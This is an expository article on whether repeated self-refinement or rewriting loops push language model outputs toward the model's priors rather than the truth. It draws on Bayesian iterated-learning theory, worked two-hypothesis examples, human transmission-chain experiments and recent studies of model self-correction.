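# Do repeated self-refinement loops pull language model outputs toward priors rather than truth?

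## Refinement loops, priors and the argument that connects them

A refinement loop feeds a language model's output back into a model for criticism and revision, for one or more rounds. Writers use these loops to polish abstracts, programmers use them to clean up code, and automated agents use them to check an answer before acting on it. The extra rounds are meant to catch problems left in the first output.

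Research on human communication gives a reason to doubt that repeated refinement makes text more accurate. In a transmission chain, each person receives the previous person's version of something and passes on their own. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett described such chains, using stories and pictures, in 1932. Later work found that the final version tends to reflect the leanings of the people in the chain and can depend little on the original. If a language model revising its own text resembles such a chain, repeated refinement may move the text toward what the model already tended to produce, whether or not that is true.

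### One call, one round

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and generates another text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks. At temperature 1, it samples tokens at the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favor the most likely tokens, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely one. Above temperature 0, the same question can therefore get different answers. The model's first-pass distribution is the spread of answers it gives when asked the same question many times, starting fresh each time.

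*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used form of the loop, in which one model writes a draft, critiques it and revises it. In one example, the model is asked for code that adds up the numbers from 1 to N. The first call returns a program that adds them one by one. A second call, given the task and the program, criticizes the code as slow and suggests the formula n(n+1)/2. A third call, which also receives the critique, returns a one-line program that uses the formula. The last two steps repeat until the critique signals that nothing remains to fix or a set number of rounds has passed.

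### What the next call receives

Loops differ most in what goes into the next prompt. In a **revision loop** the next call receives the question and the last answer. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, write this as

ŷ⁽²⁾ ~ p(y | x, ŷ⁽¹⁾)

where x is the question, ŷ⁽¹⁾ the first answer, and the revised answer ŷ⁽²⁾ a draw from the model's distribution given both. Some versions keep more: the prompts of Madaan and colleagues carry every earlier draft and critique. A revision loop with no other input is intrinsic self-correction. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) separates it from revision guided by external feedback, such as search results, the outcome of running code, or comments from people or other models. A gain that depends on such help does not show that the model could have found its own mistake.

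In a **rewriting loop**, each model call receives only the text from the previous call, so if one round drops a figure, the model can restore it in the next only by guessing. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise scientific abstracts ten times. Each prompt contained the paper's title and the latest version of the abstract, and the original appeared only in the first round. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) built similar chains of model calls in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, and *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two everyday examples, repeated translation and repeated rephrasing.

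A **retraining loop** changes the model itself. Developers train a new version on text that an earlier version wrote or graded, so any drift becomes part of the weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) and affects every later prompt. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the same self-generated judgement can serve as a reward that updates the weights or as a critique that guides a revision at run time.

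### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Someone meets a man and wants to guess how long he will live. To keep the sums small, suppose that only three lifespans are possible, 60, 80 and 100 years, and that before learning anything about this man the guesser gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Those numbers are the prior. The man turns out to be 70. The likelihood is the probability of that observation under each hypothesis: a man who lives to 80 spends one year in eighty at the age of 70, so the chance of meeting him at that age is 1/80. For a man who lives to 100 it is 1/100, and for one who dies at 60 it is zero. Bayes' rule combines the two:

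P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)

Here h is a hypothesis, d is the data, and P(d) is the probability of the data averaged over all hypotheses, which makes the results sum to one. The resulting probabilities, called the posterior, are 0 for 60 years, 0.79 for 80 and 0.21 for 100. If the man had been 20, the posterior would have been 0.26, 0.58 and 0.16, close to the prior, because meeting a man of 20 is possible under all three hypotheses and does little to distinguish them.

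Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, suggest interpreting a prior as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a hypothesis. On their account, the prior includes everything that makes a hypothesis easy or hard to learn, such as data from other domains, memory limits and the biases of the learning algorithm. This interpretation suits language models because it does not require them to have beliefs.

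In iterated learning, each such learner infers a hypothesis from the previous learner's output and uses it to produce data for the next. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied this method to the lifespan guess with GPT-4. They gave the model a man's age, asked it to predict his lifespan, drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and passed only the new age to the next call.

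### Three things called a prior

Writers on language models use the word "prior" for at least three things, and the argument about refinement loops changes with the choice.

The strict sense is the one just given, a probability for each hypothesis before the evidence. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found something close to it inside several families of models, though at the level of single tokens. They could write a model's output as

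p(w | context) ∝ p_unigram(w)^λ × L(w)

where p_unigram(w) is the frequency of token w in the training text and L(w) is a factor that depends on the context. The exponent λ measures how strongly plain word frequency enters the prediction. It fell as a coherent passage went on and stayed high when the researchers shuffled the passage's tokens, so it tracked how informative the context was and not how long. This is a prior over the next token, which is still some distance from a prior over answers to a question.

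A second use of "prior" refers to the distribution of a model's first-pass answers. In *ClashEval* (2024), the "prior" is the answer a model gives without a reference document, which the experimenters then set against the document's contents. Tao and colleagues estimate a "task prior" for each question by collecting fresh answers without showing the model its earlier draft, then averaging the answers' embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning). Strictly speaking, a first-pass distribution is already a posterior because the model has processed the question, so it is prior only to the draft under revision.

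In its loosest use, "prior" means a general tendency toward certain styles or content. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models to pick any word, eight times each where possible. They answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. When asked to name a tree, they answered "oak" 95% of the time. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, generated 1.1 million poems with 16 models and found that every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems.

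Parikh found that word frequency alone does not explain the models' taste. Their favourite answer was the most frequent word among the candidates in only 14 of 96 categories, and "serendipity" ranked 113th by frequency among the 122 words they offered. In the open models whose intermediate training stages Parikh could inspect, the largest shift toward the shared favourites came with supervised fine-tuning, when developers train a model on example responses. A text could therefore drift toward a model's taste while moving away from the most common words.

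The most plausible prior for outputs to drift toward depends on the loop. In a revision loop, it is the model's first-pass distribution, because the model still sees the question at each step. In a rewriting loop, less and less of the source may survive, which leaves more room for the model's general taste. For retraining, *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) treats the model's inductive biases, the patterns it learns most easily from data, as the prior.

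### Two meanings of truth, and priors that are right

"Truth" is ambiguous too. It means the correct answer when a question has an answer key, but fidelity to the source in a rewriting task, such as the one where Wu and colleagues instructed the model to preserve all claims, methods, results and numerical values. The two can conflict, because a rewrite that corrects a wrong figure in an abstract without comment is more accurate but less faithful to the source.

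Under either meaning, drift toward the prior and loss of truth are separate claims. If a model almost always names Paris as the capital of France, a pull toward its first-pass distribution would correct a draft that said Lyon. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, call the amplification of a prior's leanings a double-edged sword for this reason. They imagine a good and a bad hypothesis, with the good one slightly more probable in the prior. A single sample is then wrong about half the time, but a chain in which each learner adopts the most probable hypothesis ends up concentrated on the good one. If the bad hypothesis is slightly more probable instead, the same process concentrates on the bad one.

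In an experiment by Tao and colleagues, five models guessed the star rating that goes with a film review and then revised their guesses. All five moved further from the true rating. When models revised ratings that people had given, the changes mostly helped. The researchers attribute this to the starting points. The human guesses were further off to begin with, so a pull toward the model's usual ratings happened to reduce the error, without the model having to spot a mistake.

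Repeated rewriting can also change a text without much loss of content. The abstracts that Wu and colleagues had a model rewrite settled into a form the model then barely changed. A second model compared versions of ten of them and judged the technical content intact throughout. Ten abstracts and one automated judge are weak evidence, and *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* cites earlier work in which repeated generation distorted information even though the prompts asked for the meaning to stay the same. Still, the result is enough to show that a text can change without becoming less faithful.

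### The argument in four premises

The case against refinement loops can now be put in order.

1. A chain of Bayesian learners who see only each other's output ends at their prior.
2. A language model call approximates such a learner.
3. In a refinement loop nothing about the truth enters after the start.
4. Nothing in the loop selects for truth.

Conclusion: more rounds bring the output nearer the prior and no nearer the truth.

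Griffiths and Kalish proved Premise 1 for learners who share a prior and sample from their posteriors. Their theorem fits a rewriting loop better than a revision loop, because a revision loop includes the original question in every prompt. The argument can be adapted to revision loops by holding the question fixed and treating the distribution of first-pass answers as the prior. It then predicts that revised answers will, in the long run, have the same distribution as fresh ones, so the extra rounds will use more compute than asking again with no benefit.

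On premise 2, Ren and colleagues apply the theory directly to language models and say it covers the method of Madaan and colleagues, because using the same unchanged model at every step guarantees a shared prior. They concede that the fit is imperfect, since learners in the theory pass on examples, whereas a critique is an evaluation. Temperature is another difficulty. Zhu and Griffiths fixed it at 1 so that each call would correspond to a sample from the posterior, but Madaan and colleagues used 0.7, and Wu and colleagues ran one of their conditions at 0.

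Premise 3 can hold while the conclusion fails, because a model can improve its answer without new information. A question such as 17 × 24 already fixes its answer; a bad first attempt lacks computation, and a second call supplies more of it. In the example of the sum from 1 to N, the critique brought out a formula the weights already contained. Tao and colleagues make a stronger claim than premise 3. They hold that, without external information, a revision conditioned on the model's own answer cannot reduce uncertainty about the target, and they offer this as a prediction that experiments could refute. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports that revision without new evidence raised the accuracy of the small model Llama-3.1-8B by 25.5 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, even though it also turned 19.1% of the initially correct answers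 into wrong ones.

The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 4. A critique is an attempt at selection. If it leads the model to change wrong answers more often than right ones, and to change them for the better, the loop gains accuracy without outside help. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* lists reasons to expect poor selection, including inconsistent judgements and models' tendency to favour their own outputs. But poor selection would not satisfy the premise as stated, which requires that there be no selection at all.

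The next section proves premise 1. Separate later sections cover the Bayesian reading of language models (premise 2), outside information (premise 3) and the reliability of critics (premise 4). The sections on rewriting, accuracy, questions whose familiar answer is wrong, and loops with other or retrained models test the conclusion directly.

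## Why a chain of Bayesian learners ends at its prior

### From Bartlett's owl to a model of learning

In one of Bartlett's chains, the first person drew a picture of an owl from memory, and after twenty rounds people were drawing a cat (Chazelle and Wang, 2016, *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*). It looked as if people's expectations had replaced the original, but Bartlett had no independent measure of them, so he could not confirm this explanation from the drawings.

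In the late 1990s the linguist Simon Kirby and other researchers began to simulate such chains on computers to find out whether transmission alone could give languages their structure. In Kirby's iterated learning model, the hypotheses are languages and the data are pairs of meanings and signals. Kirby reviews the results in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (2017). Chains that began with random pairings developed compositional languages, in which the meaning of a phrase follows from the meanings of its parts. This happened with both neural networks and symbolic grammar learners. Up to a point, it happened faster when each learner saw less of the language.

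Kirby also raises a sceptic's objection that the learning algorithms may have favoured compositional languages from the start, and that the chain only revealed this preference. The early simulations could not settle the matter, because nobody could say exactly what preferences a given neural network had. Griffiths and Kalish avoided this problem by using Bayesian learners, whose preferences are a prior that the modeller has to write down.

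### The theorem and its proof

In Griffiths and Kalish's model, each learner samples a hypothesis from its posterior distribution and passes on only the new data d that this hypothesis generates. Each learner's hypothesis therefore depends on earlier ones only through the previous learner's hypothesis, which makes the sequence of hypotheses a Markov chain.

If learner n−1 holds hypothesis j, the probability that learner n picks hypothesis i is

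P(hₙ = i | hₙ₋₁ = j) = Σ_d P(i | d) P(d | j)

where Σ_d means a sum over all the data sets that learner n−1 might produce. Each term multiplies the chance of producing d from hypothesis j by the chance of picking i after seeing d.

Now suppose that learner n−1 holds each hypothesis j with exactly its prior probability P(j). The probability that learner n holds hypothesis i is then

Σ_j Σ_d P(i | d) P(d | j) P(j)

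= Σ_d P(i | d) P(d)

= Σ_d P(d | i) P(i) = P(i)

The second line follows because summing P(d | j) P(j) over all hypotheses j gives P(d), the overall probability of the data. The third line uses Bayes' rule to replace P(i | d) P(d) with P(d | i) P(i). The probabilities of all possible data sets under hypothesis i add up to one, which leaves P(i). So if one learner's hypothesis is drawn from the prior, the next learner's is too, which makes the prior a stationary distribution of the chain.

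The chain is guaranteed to approach its stationary distribution from every starting point only if it is ergodic. For a finite set of hypotheses, two conditions are enough. The chain must be able to get from any hypothesis to any other in some number of steps, and it must not be locked into a fixed cycle. The first condition fails if learners can always identify the previous learner's hypothesis from the data without error, because each then adopts that hypothesis and the chain never leaves its starting point. The second fails if two hypotheses always swap places, because the starting point then determines the hypothesis at every even-numbered step.

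Griffiths and Kalish also noticed that this procedure is Gibbs sampling, which statisticians already used to draw samples from a joint distribution of several variables when direct sampling was too hard. The statistician starts from arbitrary values and redraws one variable at a time from its distribution given the current values of the others. A chain of learners does this with two variables, alternately drawing a hypothesis given the data and data given the hypothesis. The distribution of the pair therefore converges to the joint distribution P(d | h) P(h).

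The data that learners produce converge to the prior predictive distribution, which is the distribution of data generated by hypotheses drawn from the prior. Learners need not settle on a single hypothesis for this to hold, since averaging their predictions over the whole posterior produces the same chain of data. This helps when applying the theorem to language models, which produce text without an explicit hypothesis.

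By some standard measures, the distance between a Gibbs sampler's current distribution and its target shrinks geometrically, so the chain's gap to the prior narrows by a roughly constant factor at each step. Griffiths and Kalish offer the intuition that the chain moves toward the prior because the first learner's data enter only once, while the prior acts again at every step.

The theorem assumes that all the learners share a prior, that they know how likely each hypothesis is to produce each set of data, and that each learns only from the one before. Later sections cover models with different priors and loops that receive outside information.

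### Two hypotheses, worked through

Suppose there are two hypotheses, h₁ and h₂, with prior probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and h₂ is true. Each learner passes on a single datum, which points to the learner's hypothesis 90% of the time and to the other 10% of the time.

If a learner receives a datum pointing to h₁, the datum agrees with the prior, and the posterior probability of h₁ is 0.72/0.74, or 0.973. If the datum points to h₂, it conflicts with the prior, and the posterior probability of h₁ falls to 0.08/0.26, or 0.308. A learner who sees evidence for h₂, the true hypothesis, therefore still picks h₁ almost a third of the time.

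The chance of moving from h₂ to h₁ combines the two cases:

0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308 = 0.374

The same sum for a move from h₁ to h₂ is

0.9 × 0.027 + 0.1 × 0.692 = 0.094

A chain that starts at the truth, h₂, is at h₂ with probability 0.63 after one step, 0.43 after two and 0.32 after three. This probability converges to 0.2, the prior probability of h₂. If the chain starts at h₁ instead, the probability that it is at h₂ rises towards the same value.

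With two hypotheses, a short formula gives the long-run share of h₁:

share of h₁ = P(h₂→h₁) / [P(h₂→h₁) + P(h₁→h₂)]

Here it gives 0.374/0.468, or 0.8. Once 80% of chains are at h₁ and 20% are at h₂, those proportions stay constant, because about 7.5% of all chains move in each direction at each step (37.4% of those at h₂ and 9.4% of those at h₁). Each chain keeps switching between the two hypotheses and spends about four-fifths of its time at h₁, so "converging to the prior" does not mean ending at the single most probable hypothesis.

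The speed depends on a number that mathematicians call the second eigenvalue of the table of transition probabilities. For two hypotheses it is

λ₂ = 1 − P(h₂→h₁) − P(h₁→h₂)

which is 0.53 here. Each step multiplies the remaining distance from the prior by this number. The starting gap of 0.8 shrinks to 0.43, then 0.23, then 0.12.

The theorem leaves out selection, which matters for the fourth premise of the argument against refinement loops. Griffiths and Kalish extend their model to a large population in which each new learner learns from a random member. The share of people who hold each hypothesis then converges to its prior probability, provided that all hypotheses are equally good at attracting learners. They warn that unequal success could easily break this result. Suppose that in the example, each person who holds the true hypothesis attracts twice as many learners as each person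 who holds the false one. The share who hold the true hypothesis then settles at 39%, up from 20%, but most people still hold the hypothesis that the prior favours.

### Learners who pick the most probable hypothesis

So far the learners have sampled hypotheses from their posteriors. A learner could instead always choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, which gives the best chance of recovering what the previous learner believed. This changes where the chain ends.

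In the example, a learner who maximises always picks the hypothesis its datum points to, since even a datum pointing to h₂ gives h₂ a posterior probability of 0.69. Errors come only from misleading data, which are equally common in both directions, so the chain ends with each hypothesis at 0.5 and the prior has no influence. If the data are only 75% reliable, the prior outweighs any single datum. Every learner then picks h₁, so a chain that started at the truth, h₂, moves to h₁ in one step and stays there. The table gives the long-run results for these cases and for cases in which each learner receives three data.

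| Data each learner receives | How the learner chooses | Long-run share of h₁ | Second eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, 90% reliable | Samples | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| One, 90% reliable | Picks the most probable | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| One, 75% reliable | Samples | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| One, 75% reliable | Picks the most probable | 1.00 | 0 |
| Three, each 90% reliable | Samples | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Three, each 90% reliable | Picks the most probable | 0.50 | 0.94 |

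Maximising can also turn a slight preference into a near-universal outcome. Griffiths and Kalish consider data that sometimes fit both hypotheses equally well. Suppose half of all data are uninformative in this way and the rest are 95% reliable. A learner who maximises picks h₁ after every uninformative datum, even if its prior probability is only slightly higher. Their formulas then give h₁ a long-run share of about 95%, whether its prior probability is 0.51 or 0.94. With learners who sample, h₁'s long-run share would equal its prior probability, 51% or 94%.

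Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, found a larger effect in a toy model of grammar. A language in their model assigns each of four meanings to one of four classes, as verbs fall into conjugations, which makes 256 possible languages. Four of them are completely regular, with every meaning in the same class. The learners had a weak preference for regularity, with the prior probability of a completely regular language 1.7 times that of a completely irregular one. The four regular languages had a combined prior probability of about 2.3%, but after many generations of learners who maximised, their combined share was 58% when each learner saw ten examples, 70% with six and 84% with three.

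The amount of data affects the final outcome when learners maximise. With fewer examples, more decisions depend on the prior, and in each of these a maximising learner chooses the preferred language. The amount of data doesn't have this effect when learners sample. Griffiths and Kalish simulated sampling learners who received between one and ten utterances, and the long-run shares matched the prior in every case.

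These results limit what an observer can infer from the end of a chain. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* reports the conclusion of Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007) that the strength of a learner's bias may be unrelated to how strongly languages come to show it. If every run of a refinement loop ends with the same phrasing, the model may have a strong bias toward that phrasing, or the loop may have magnified a slight one. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* (Smith, Perfors and colleagues, 2017) likewise concludes from experiments and a Bayesian model that the relationship between learners' biases and the structure of languages is not straightforward.

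### Tests with people

People are not ideal Bayesian learners, so it takes experiments to find out whether human chains behave this way. Unlike Bartlett, the psychologists who ran the later tests mostly chose tasks for which they already had some evidence of what people expected.

A study of function learning tested 288 undergraduates at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette. On each trial, the participant saw a horizontal bar and set the height of a vertical bar to match a hidden rule relating height to length. During training, the computer then displayed the correct height. After 50 training trials, the participant took a test without feedback, and those answers became the "correct" heights for the next person in the chain. The study ran eight chains of nine people from each of four starting rules: a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve and random pairings. Earlier research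 had found that people most easily learn rules in which height rises in a straight line with length.

Of the 32 chains, 28 ended on the rising line. Eight of those had started there, so the stronger evidence is that 20 of the other 24 chains also ended there. Three chains ended on the falling line, and one did not settle. The theorem predicts a distribution of outcomes, so the three falling lines are compatible with it if people give such lines some prior probability. Thirty-two chains are too few to measure that probability.

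*Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning* (Griffiths, Christian and Kalish, 2006) reports a more exact comparison. Participants saw drawings of amoebae whose nuclei varied in shape, colour and size, which gives eight possible amoebae. A "species" was any set of four. There are 70 such sets, and only six follow a rule about a single feature, such as "all the round ones". On each trial, participants saw two members of a species and chose which of the 15 sets containing both was the species. The computer then picked two members of the chosen set at random and showed them to the same participant on a later trial in that chain. The researchers interleaved several chains in random order.

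Griffiths and colleagues estimated from the individual choices that people gave the six single-feature species a combined prior probability of 0.69. They used this estimate in the Bayesian model to predict how the mix of species would change over ten rounds. The correlation between predictions and results was 0.997, and all the chains converged on the estimated prior, wherever they had started. This evidence is somewhat weaker than the correlation suggests, because the researchers estimated the prior from the same participants' choices and dropped 48 of the 117 participants, whose answers a statistical test classed as random. Still, the model closely predicted the changes from round to round, and the researchers did not adjust the prior to match those changes.

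This design is the closest of the human studies to a model that revises its own work, because one person supplies every link in the chain. Chazelle and Wang say that such experiments fail if one person knowingly plays all the roles, because that person remembers earlier rounds. Language models avoid this problem when each call starts fresh, but not when the prompt includes all the earlier drafts.

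A single round of learning can hide a bias that becomes obvious over a chain. In *The evolution of frequency distributions*, Reali and Griffiths (2009) taught people made-up names for six objects, with two names for each. Participants heard each object named ten times, with the split between its two names ranging from 0–10 to 5–5. They then chose a name for each object ten times. In a first experiment with 30 people, the answers stayed close to the proportions in training. On average, participants chose a name 4.7 times after hearing it four times, and 3.6 times after hearing it three times. Only six people stuck to one name for each object. From this experiment alone, a reader would probably conclude that people reproduce what they hear.

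Reali and Griffiths then ran the same task as ten chains of five people. By the fourth generation, every participant used only one name for each object. To check that the procedure itself did not produce uniformity, they ran another ten chains in which people watched ten coin flips and predicted ten more. The first person in each chain saw nine flips land one way and one the other. In nine of the ten chains, the predictions moved toward an even split. These opposite results are what one would expect if the outcome depends on what people assume about names and coins.

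In the naming experiment, a model of learners who sample predicted the next person's answers better than a model of learners who maximise, giving them an average probability of 0.41 against 0.30. Reali and Griffiths did not test an intermediate learner, who raises the posterior probabilities to a power before sampling. Temperature has this effect on a language model's token probabilities, so a model at a temperature between 0 and 1 may fall between the two kinds of learner. The comparison is loose, because temperature acts on one token at a time and these learners choose among whole hypotheses.

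### How fast the starting point loses its influence

A refinement loop may stop long before it reaches its stationary distribution, so the speed of convergence matters as much as the endpoint. That speed depends mainly on how much each learner's output reveals about the hypothesis behind it. In the worked example with sampling learners, a chain that starts at the truth takes 7 steps to come within one percentage point of the prior when each learner passes on one datum. It takes 31 steps with three data per learner and more than 1,800 with ten.

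Simulations and experiments also show that chains approach the prior more slowly when each learner sees more data. In the simulations in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2005), some languages dominated for hundreds of steps when each learner saw ten utterances. In the amoeba experiment, chains came close to the prior within two or three rounds when people saw two members of a species. When people saw three, only five sets were compatible with the evidence, and the chains were still moving after ten rounds.

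For refinement loops, the theorem therefore predicts the direction of change better than the result after a few rounds. Each call usually passes on a whole text, which may preserve a great deal of information about the previous text. Wu and colleagues stopped after ten revisions. A chain that preserves that much information could in principle stay near its starting point for all ten, even if its stationary distribution were far from the truth.

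Convergence also takes longer when what is being learned is more complicated. *Analyzing the rate at which languages lose the influence of a common ancestor* treats a language as a set of n yes-or-no settings and finds that the ancestor's influence disappears after on the order of n log n generations. Doubling the number of settings therefore somewhat more than doubles the number of generations.

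Different features of an output can converge at different speeds. In the naming chains, learners came to use a single name per object within four generations, but the choice of name takes much longer to reflect the prior. Under the sampling model that Reali and Griffiths fitted to their data, once a learner has seen one name ten times out of ten, the other has only about a 2% chance of reappearing in the next learner's answers. The prior favors neither name, so in the very long run each should dominate half the time. After five generations, though, the name that was more common at the start still has a large advantage. Similarly, a text in a rewriting loop could take on the model's style within a few rounds while much of its content still depends on the original.

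Chains can avoid converging to the prior even without outside information, if learners pass on more data as the chain grows. Chazelle and Wang prove that the amount needs to rise only with the logarithm of the learner's position in the chain. In the two-hypothesis example, their formula gives 29 data points for the first learner and 72 for the thousandth. Following the formula keeps each learner at the true hypothesis with a probability of at least 0.9, however long the chain runs.

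## How information from outside changes where the chain ends

In the chains described so far, only the first learner receives data from the world. Many refinement loops also receive outside information in later rounds. A revision loop repeats the question in every prompt, and a coding agent may run new tests every round. The two-hypothesis example can show what each addition does. As before, h₁ has a prior probability of 0.8 and h₂ has 0.2, each datum is 90% reliable, and h₂ is true.

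### A question that every learner sees

Let x be the question, and suppose that every learner sees it together with the latest draft, d. Griffiths and Kalish's proof still works once x appears as a condition in every probability. If learner n−1 holds each hypothesis j with probability P(j | x), the probability that learner n holds hypothesis i is

Σ_j Σ_d P(i | d, x) P(d | j, x) P(j | x)

= Σ_d P(i | d, x) P(d | x)

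= Σ_d P(d | i, x) P(i | x) = P(i | x)

The stationary distribution is now the posterior given the question, P(h | x), instead of the prior P(h). A learner who samples also draws its first answers from this distribution. After enough rounds, the loop's answers still depend on the question but no longer on the starting draft, and they are no better than fresh ones.

This result is derived from the theorem and is not a finding about language models. Like the theorem, it assumes that the learners are identical, that they sample, and that they judge the drafts correctly. It also requires the question to stay the same. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, note that observations of the world can count as part of a shared prior only if all the learners have made exactly the same observations. A revision loop meets this condition because each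 prompt repeats the question word for word.

Suppose the question in the example is a single datum that points to h₂. The posterior probability of h₂ is then 0.69, and the chain settles at that probability instead of at 0.2. A chain that starts from the wrong answer is at h₂ with probability 0.28 after one round, 0.44 after two and 0.54 after three. For a chain that starts from the right answer, the probability falls to 0.88, 0.80 and 0.76. Both approach 0.69 with more rounds, so revision improves bad drafts on average but makes good ones worse. The film ratings that Tao and colleagues studied fit only half of this account, because revision made the models' own guesses worse and the theorem predicts no change for them.

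When a chain starts from the model's own first answer, the theorem predicts flat accuracy from the first round on, because that answer is already a draw from P(h | x). Individual answers still change. In the example, about 8.5% of chains move from the right answer to the wrong one in each round, and the same share move the other way. Someone who looked only at the corrected answers would wrongly think the loop was improving accuracy.

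The prediction does not depend on how much a draft reveals. If every draft states its answer so plainly that the next learner adopts it, a loop that starts from the model's own answers will have the same accuracy at every round, although a bad draft from elsewhere will persist. Accuracy also stays the same if learners ignore the drafts and answer afresh. Misjudging how reliable the drafts are does change the long-run result. If learners treat them as 99% reliable when the true figure is 90%, the long-run share of h₂ falls from 0.69 to 0.54, because each learner mistakes random errors in the drafts for strong evidence.

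Learners who maximise can end somewhere else. If the question outweighs any single draft, they all give the answer that the question makes most probable, right or wrong. Suppose the question's datum misleadingly points to h₁. The probability of h₁ is then 0.97, which no draft can overturn, so every round returns the wrong answer. If the datum points to h₂ instead, the first learner answers correctly, but h₂'s probability of 0.69 is too low to outweigh a conflicting draft that is 90% reliable. Later learners therefore follow the latest draft, and the probability of a correct answer drifts from 1 down to 0.5. If drafts were only 65% reliable, the question would outweigh them and the chain would stay at h₂.

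### New evidence at every round

Suppose each learner now also receives its own datum from the world, in addition to the one from its predecessor. The datum from the world points to h₂ 90% of the time because h₂ is true. This is similar to a language model that gets its last draft and a new search result at each round.

A lone learner who sees one world datum picks h₂ with probability 0.63. A learner in the chain also sees its predecessor's output, yet it does worse in the long run. If both data point to h₂, it picks h₂ with probability 0.95, but if they disagree, they cancel out and the probability returns to the prior, 0.2. Overall, a learner picks h₂ 81% of the time if its predecessor held h₂ and 25% of the time if its predecessor held h₁. The long-run share of h₂ is therefore 0.25/(0.25 + 0.19), or 0.57.

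The trouble is that each learner treats its predecessor's output as a second, independent observation of the world. It gives that output the weight of a datum that is right 90% of the time, when in the long run the output points to the truth only 55% of the time. The output also carries the influence of the prior, which the learner then applies again. The chain therefore exaggerates the prior in whichever direction it leans:

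| Prior probability of the true hypothesis | Lone learner with one world datum | Chain with a new world datum at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The damage is much greater for learners who maximise. With a prior of 0.2 on the true hypothesis, h₂, a lone maximiser is right 90% of the time because it follows its one datum. In the chain, a maximiser picks h₂ only when both of its data favour it, and in the long run learners choose h₂ 32% of the time.

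Beppu and Griffiths (2009), in *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet*, studied such chains to find out when knowledge accumulates over generations. They varied whether learners observed the world and what they received from the previous learner. In their mathematical analysis, learners who combined their predecessor's behaviour with data from the world ended up about as well informed as somebody with the world data alone. Montrey and Shultz (2010), in *Evolution of Social Learning Strategies*, give the limit as

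Σ_w P(h | w) P(w | h*)

where w is a learner's data from the world and h* is the true hypothesis. This is the average posterior of a lone learner. In the two-hypothesis example the formula is exact when the prior is even and only approximate otherwise, as the table shows.

Beppu and Griffiths found the same thing in a laboratory experiment in which chains of people learned a function. The chains did no better than single learners when participants received their predecessor's examples mixed with examples from the world, but they eventually found the correct function when participants instead passed on their whole theory of how the world worked.

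### Passing on beliefs

In the mathematical version of the successful condition, called **posterior passing**, each learner passes on its full posterior. The next learner adopts this as its prior and updates it with a new datum from the world. The chain keeps the information from every datum and counts the original prior only once, so the tenth learner has the same posterior as one person who has seen all ten data. In the example, the original prior favours h₁, but the average probability of h₂ rises from 0.63 for the first learner to 0.81 for the second, 0.89 for the third and 0.998 for the tenth.

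Montrey and Shultz checked that this does not depend on learners forming a single chain. They simulated 2,304 agents on a grid, each trying to work out which of four places usually held the most food. Every new agent learned from five members of the previous generation. Each place started with a probability of 0.25, and agents who only imitated returned to that figure. Agents who imitated and made their own observation stayed partway between the prior and the truth, at 0.37 according to the formula above. With posterior passing, the probability of the correct place approached 1.

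When the three kinds of agent competed to reproduce, posterior passers soon made up most of the population. But when the best place changed very often, evolution favoured agents who combined imitation with their own observations, presumably because inherited confidence is a handicap when the facts behind it go out of date.

Posterior passing also depends on the evidence being new. If no learner after the first observes anything, the chain preserves the first learner's beliefs instead of sliding back to the prior, but it doesn't improve them. If each learner counts the same question as new evidence, confidence rises without justification. Counting a question that points to h₂ three times raises the probability of h₂ from 0.2 to 0.69, then to 0.95 and then to 0.995. A misleading question would raise confidence in h₁ in the same way. A revision loop that passes on its confidence and repeats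 the question could make this mistake.

Bryson (2010), in *Cultural Ratcheting Results Primarily from Semantic Compression*, objects to the claim that accumulation requires the communication of beliefs. Bryson argues that this claim would make it impossible to explain how people came to communicate beliefs, and that the simulations behind iterated learning already show accumulation without such communication. The objection has force against a general claim about culture. But Kirby's simulated chains accumulated structure that made languages easier to learn, which can happen without anyone in the chain knowing more about the world.

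### How much has to get through

A language model's draft usually states one answer, perhaps with some reasons, so it conveys more than a bare example but less than a full posterior. *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony* (Whalen, Maurits and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment on a similar intermediate case, with 927 people in 45 chains. Participants saw eight blocks that differed in three features and had to decide which four were "blickets", which gives 70 possible answers, as in the amoeba experiment. Each person received the previous participant's complete answer and then watched a machine test two, four or six of the blocks. The machine tested each block five times, lighting up 90% of the time for a blicket and 10% of the time for any other block.

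The chains improved at first, then made little further progress in most conditions. When people saw two blocks tested, the five generations after the first made fewer errors than the first, which had received no answer from anyone. How far a chain got depended on how hard the category was and how many tests each person saw. The researchers' model produced the same plateau when learners passed on a single answer, but when they passed on their posterior instead, the chain always reached the correct category.

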